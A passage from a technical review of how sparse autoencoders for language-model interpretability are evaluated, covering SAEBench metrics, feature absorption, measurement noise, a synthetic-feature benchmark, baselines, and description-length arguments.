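| | Clean | Partly absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Code for plain red | 1 on r | 1 on r |
| Code for crimson | 1 on r, 1 on c | 0.2 on r, 1.28 on m |
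| Active latents on crimson | 2 | 2 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm on crimson | 2 | 1.48 |

Both dictionaries have the same error and L0, so no trade-off curve can distinguish them, even though the red latent in the absorbed dictionary is almost off on crimson. If absorption is complete, L0 on crimson drops to 1, and the absorbed dictionary has the better curve despite being the worse dictionary.

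### What each interpretability measure captures

To measure automated interpretability, SAEBench has a language model describe a latent based on texts that activate it. A judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate the latent. Two of these texts contain the latent's strongest activations, two come from a sample weighted by activation, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents that are not dead.

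A judge who always answered "no" would score 10/14, or 0.71, if none of the random texts activated the latent. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average score of 0.839 for a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. This average is less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score.

The test also barely measures what a latent misses. A latent for red that fails to activate on crimson loses points only if one of the ten random texts mentions crimson. Narrow latents are easy to describe, so replacing a general latent with one for each word could raise the average score. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally had higher interpretability scores but more absorption, although the increase in absorption was small for Matryoshka SAEs.

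SAEBench's sparse probing metric uses classification tasks from five datasets. For each task, it averages every latent's activation over the tokens of a text, picks the latents whose averages differ most between the two classes, and trains a classifier on them. Averaging can hide gaps in what a latent detects, because a latent for French that fails on some French words will usually fire elsewhere in the same text. A latent can also do well by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the word "she" in biographies of nurses.

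**Concept erasure.** Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) delete the latents for a concept and check what a classifier can still detect. This is a demanding test because the concept disappears only if the chosen latents contain all of it. The scores depend on how many latents the test deletes. With 500 deleted, Chanin found that both scores fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With ten deleted, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs he tracked. He concludes that researchers should not use either test to judge SAEs.

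A related test, RAVEL, checks whether one fact can be changed without changing others. For example, it copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Changing a few influential latents may be enough to score well, so a good score doesn't show that those latents contain the whole concept.

**Absorption.** SAEBench replaces the yes-or-no count of absorption with a fraction. It takes the direction p of a classifier for the general feature and measures how much of that direction comes from the feature's main latents and how much from others:

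absorption = (contribution of other latents along p) / (contribution of main and other latents along p)

In the example above, p is r. On crimson, the red latent contributes 0.2 and the merged latent 0.8, so absorption is 0.8. The older count would have missed this case because the red latent still fires. However, the new fraction can count accidental overlap as absorption, because the published settings include any active latent that points even slightly along p.

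Both versions of the absorption metric test only first letters. An SAE can also score well because it lacks the specific latents needed for absorption, as in a narrow dictionary, even though hedging is worst there.

### How the ranking of SAEs changes

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The table gives their results for the Gemma SAEs with 65,000 latents. The P-annealing SAE is a ReLU SAE whose sparsity penalty changes shape during training.

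| Measure | Best type | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK | Then TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | P-annealing beats Gated; ReLU is last |
| SCR, TPP and RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU is last |
| Sparse probing with one latent, L0 of 40 to 200 | Matryoshka | Most scores are close together |
| Sparse probing with one latent, any L0 | ReLU, with an L0 above 200 | |

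Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven on the trade-off curve but first on five of the benchmark's eight measures. They led by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption, though this lead often disappeared at L0s above 200. They did not lead on SCR in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly.

The best L0 also depends on the measure. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at L0s above 400, while latents were often easier to describe at lower L0s. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and advise against combining the measures into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

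These results do not independently confirm those of Bussmann and colleagues, whose Matryoshka experiments used the same model and layer and many of the same tests. Karvonen also worked on both papers.

### How much of a difference is noise

Chanin ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE, with a different random seed each time. From the spread he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

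| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. Sparse probing becomes much more reliable with more datasets and a more careful choice of classifier.

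Training is another source of noise. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. On several others, including SCR with five or ten latents deleted, a different version scored best with each seed.

Researchers often use such tests to choose between small variations of a method. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, preferred fixed prefix lengths to random ones because of slightly better results on sparse probing and SCR, but such small differences now look like weak evidence. The tests are more reliable for large differences between types of SAE. When Chanin compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels, the measures broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average rank correlation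 of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar SAEs.

### Testing on data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Each activation takes four steps:

1. Draw which features are present. Common ones are far more frequent than rare ones, and some tend to occur together.
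2. Remove any feature whose parent is absent. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, and at most one child of the same parent can be present.
3. Give each remaining feature a strength, which is larger for a child if its parent is strong.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a fixed bias.

An average input has 34 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on these data, with 4,096 latents each, L0s from 15 to 45 and five seeds. They used fewer latents than features because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer too.

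They measured recovery in two ways. The first pairs atoms with true directions and averages the absolute cosine similarity. The second treats each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and computes the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures of feature recovery, with an F1 score of up to 0.88, although they reconstructed activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly to each other and ranked between the other two on both reconstruction and recovery.

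Matching pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time. To see why this helped reconstruction but not recovery, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other SAEs reconstructed activations worse, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better but recovered the features less well. With more overlap, matching pursuit can more easily find a latent that reduces the remaining error, whether or not that latent's feature is present.

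For most types, stronger correlations between features increased the variance explained but slightly lowered the F1 score, as expected if latents mix features that occur together.

Even the best SAE scored well below simple classifiers trained with the true labels. The classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to detect the features almost perfectly. Every feature in these data is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so curved features can't explain the gap. Using fewer latents than features probably explains some of it, since that encourages hedging.

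The data may favor Matryoshka SAEs, however, because the 128 root features of the trees are also the most frequent, and the first prefix of the Matryoshka SAE has exactly 128 latents. Nobody could match the prefix size to the features this way in a language model. Matryoshka SAEs also did best on data with deeper trees, but those data again had 128 roots. The benchmark also can't test the main claim for block-sparse methods, because it has no curved features.

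Chanin used the same artificial data to check the benchmark measures. When SCR deleted many latents, SAEs with better recovery tended to get lower scores.

### Baselines without learned features

A good score means little if a dictionary that has learned nothing would score almost as well. One control is to train an SAE on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and found that the SAE's latents could still be interpreted. A likely reason is that even an untrained network gives different words different activation vectors, so a latent can respond to one word and be easy to describe. An interpretable latent is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature the latent seems to represent.

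Another control keeps the trained network and removes the SAE. In SAEBench, classifiers that used single coordinates of the activation vector averaged 0.65 on sparse probing. The Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's tests scored 0.722, about seven points higher, but part of this gain may come from the SAE's size. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates at this layer, while the SAE has about 65,000 latents, and the best direction from a larger set should score higher. A dictionary of random directions with the same size and L0 would show how much of the gain comes from training.

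Principal component analysis and supervised methods are useful comparisons too. Karvonen and colleagues report that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. On RAVEL, a supervised method scored 0.87, compared with 0.706 for the Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's run.

### Finding a direction and showing its effect

An atom can match a feature's direction perfectly although its latent never fires for that feature. Bal looked for such cases in his toy network. For each feature that passed his 0.90 threshold for recovery, he ran three further checks:

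- Does the latent fire when the feature is present on its own?
- Does deleting the latent reduce the network's output for this feature more than for others?
- Does forcing the latent on, with the correct sign, raise the output for this feature more than for others?

The TopK SAE with four active latents recovered every feature, but two of the 22 matching latents never fired for their feature in 500 trials. Both had a cosine similarity above 0.999. A worse SAE with 13 active latents recovered 18 features, and three of the latents never fired.

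The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 77% of recovered features. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matching latents never fired, but most of those matches were below the 0.90 threshold and so did not count as recovered.

Both failures in the better SAE come from pairs of opposite features that share one atom, the problem described earlier for non-negative latents. Deleting the latent has no effect on the feature on the negative side. But setting one of these latents to a negative value raised the output for that feature 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs. A researcher could use this latent to steer the network but not to detect the feature.

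Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2, with 83 concepts defined by example sentences and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of their latents never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. The true directions are unknown in GPT-2, so he estimated them from the sentences. A single atom was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which could reflect a flaw in either the dictionary or the estimates.

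Suvorikova and colleagues derive how directions, firing and effects are related. Suppose the rest of the network acts on the activations as a fixed linear map J. If researchers remove latent j from one SAE and latent k from another, the similarity of the two effects is

(similarity of their activations) × (cosine between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ)

If the activations have a similarity of 0.3, the similarity of the effects can't exceed 0.3, even when the atoms are identical. But perpendicular atoms can have the same effect if J maps them to the same direction. For a real network, the formula is only an approximation that holds for small changes.

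### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length as a single measure. They imagine sending each activation vector to a friend who has the decoder. The message lists the active latents and their strengths. Naming one of D latents takes log₂ D bits, and if each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

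For GPT-2, with B = 7, they compare a typical SAE with two extremes:

| Method | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 |
| All 768 coordinates of the activation vector | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

The printed figure for the last row is 13,993, which is 7 × 1,999, so the paper seems to have multiplied two numbers that its formula adds. When they are added, the SAE still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin.

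The formula makes sparsity and dictionary size comparable. With 16,384 latents, each active latent takes 7 + 14 = 21 bits, so an L0 of 64 takes 1,344 bits. A dictionary four times as large uses 23 bits per active latent, so it gives a shorter message only if it reaches the same error with an L0 of 58 or less.

Reconstruction error needs a price as well, because this SAE explains only 93% of the variance and the other two methods lose nothing beyond rounding. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing SAEs with equal error. Fel and colleagues instead added the bits needed to send the remaining error, as in their comparison of block sizes. If the error resembles Gaussian noise spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, reducing the unexplained variance from 7% to 6% saves

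768 × ½ log₂(7/6) ≈ 85 bits

which is worth about four active latents. By the same rough calculation, the SAE's code saves 1,473 bits compared with sending the whole vector at full accuracy, and costs 1,405. At that accuracy it hardly compresses the activations at all.

Description length can penalise some unhelpful splitting that L0 rewards. Suppose two independent features each occur on 10% of inputs. Adding a third latent that replaces the other two when both features occur lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. But it raises the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per input, if we encode each latent separately and count only the bits needed to specify which latents are active.

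It does not solve absorption. Take the earlier case in which 30% of inputs are plain red and 10% are crimson. The clean red latent fires on 40% of inputs and the absorbed one on 30%:

| Dictionary | Each latent sent separately | Second latent sent only when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.44 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Absorbed | 1.35 bits | 1.30 bits |

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue for hierarchical codes by comparing the clean dictionary's 1.30 bits with the absorbed dictionary's 1.35. With the clean dictionary, the sender can omit the crimson latent whenever the red one is inactive, but the absorbed dictionary also allows the sender to omit it, whenever the red one is active. Both messages then convey whether the input is plain red, crimson or neither, so they need the same number of bits.

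The evidence that shorter descriptions are easier to interpret comes from a small experiment on handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error and judged their latents by eye. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, while sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits and denser ones had small fragments. Finding the shortest description required training many SAEs. The description length also leaves out the decoder, which is reasonable for 25,000 latents and a large collection of text, but not for a dictionary with one latent for every possible text.
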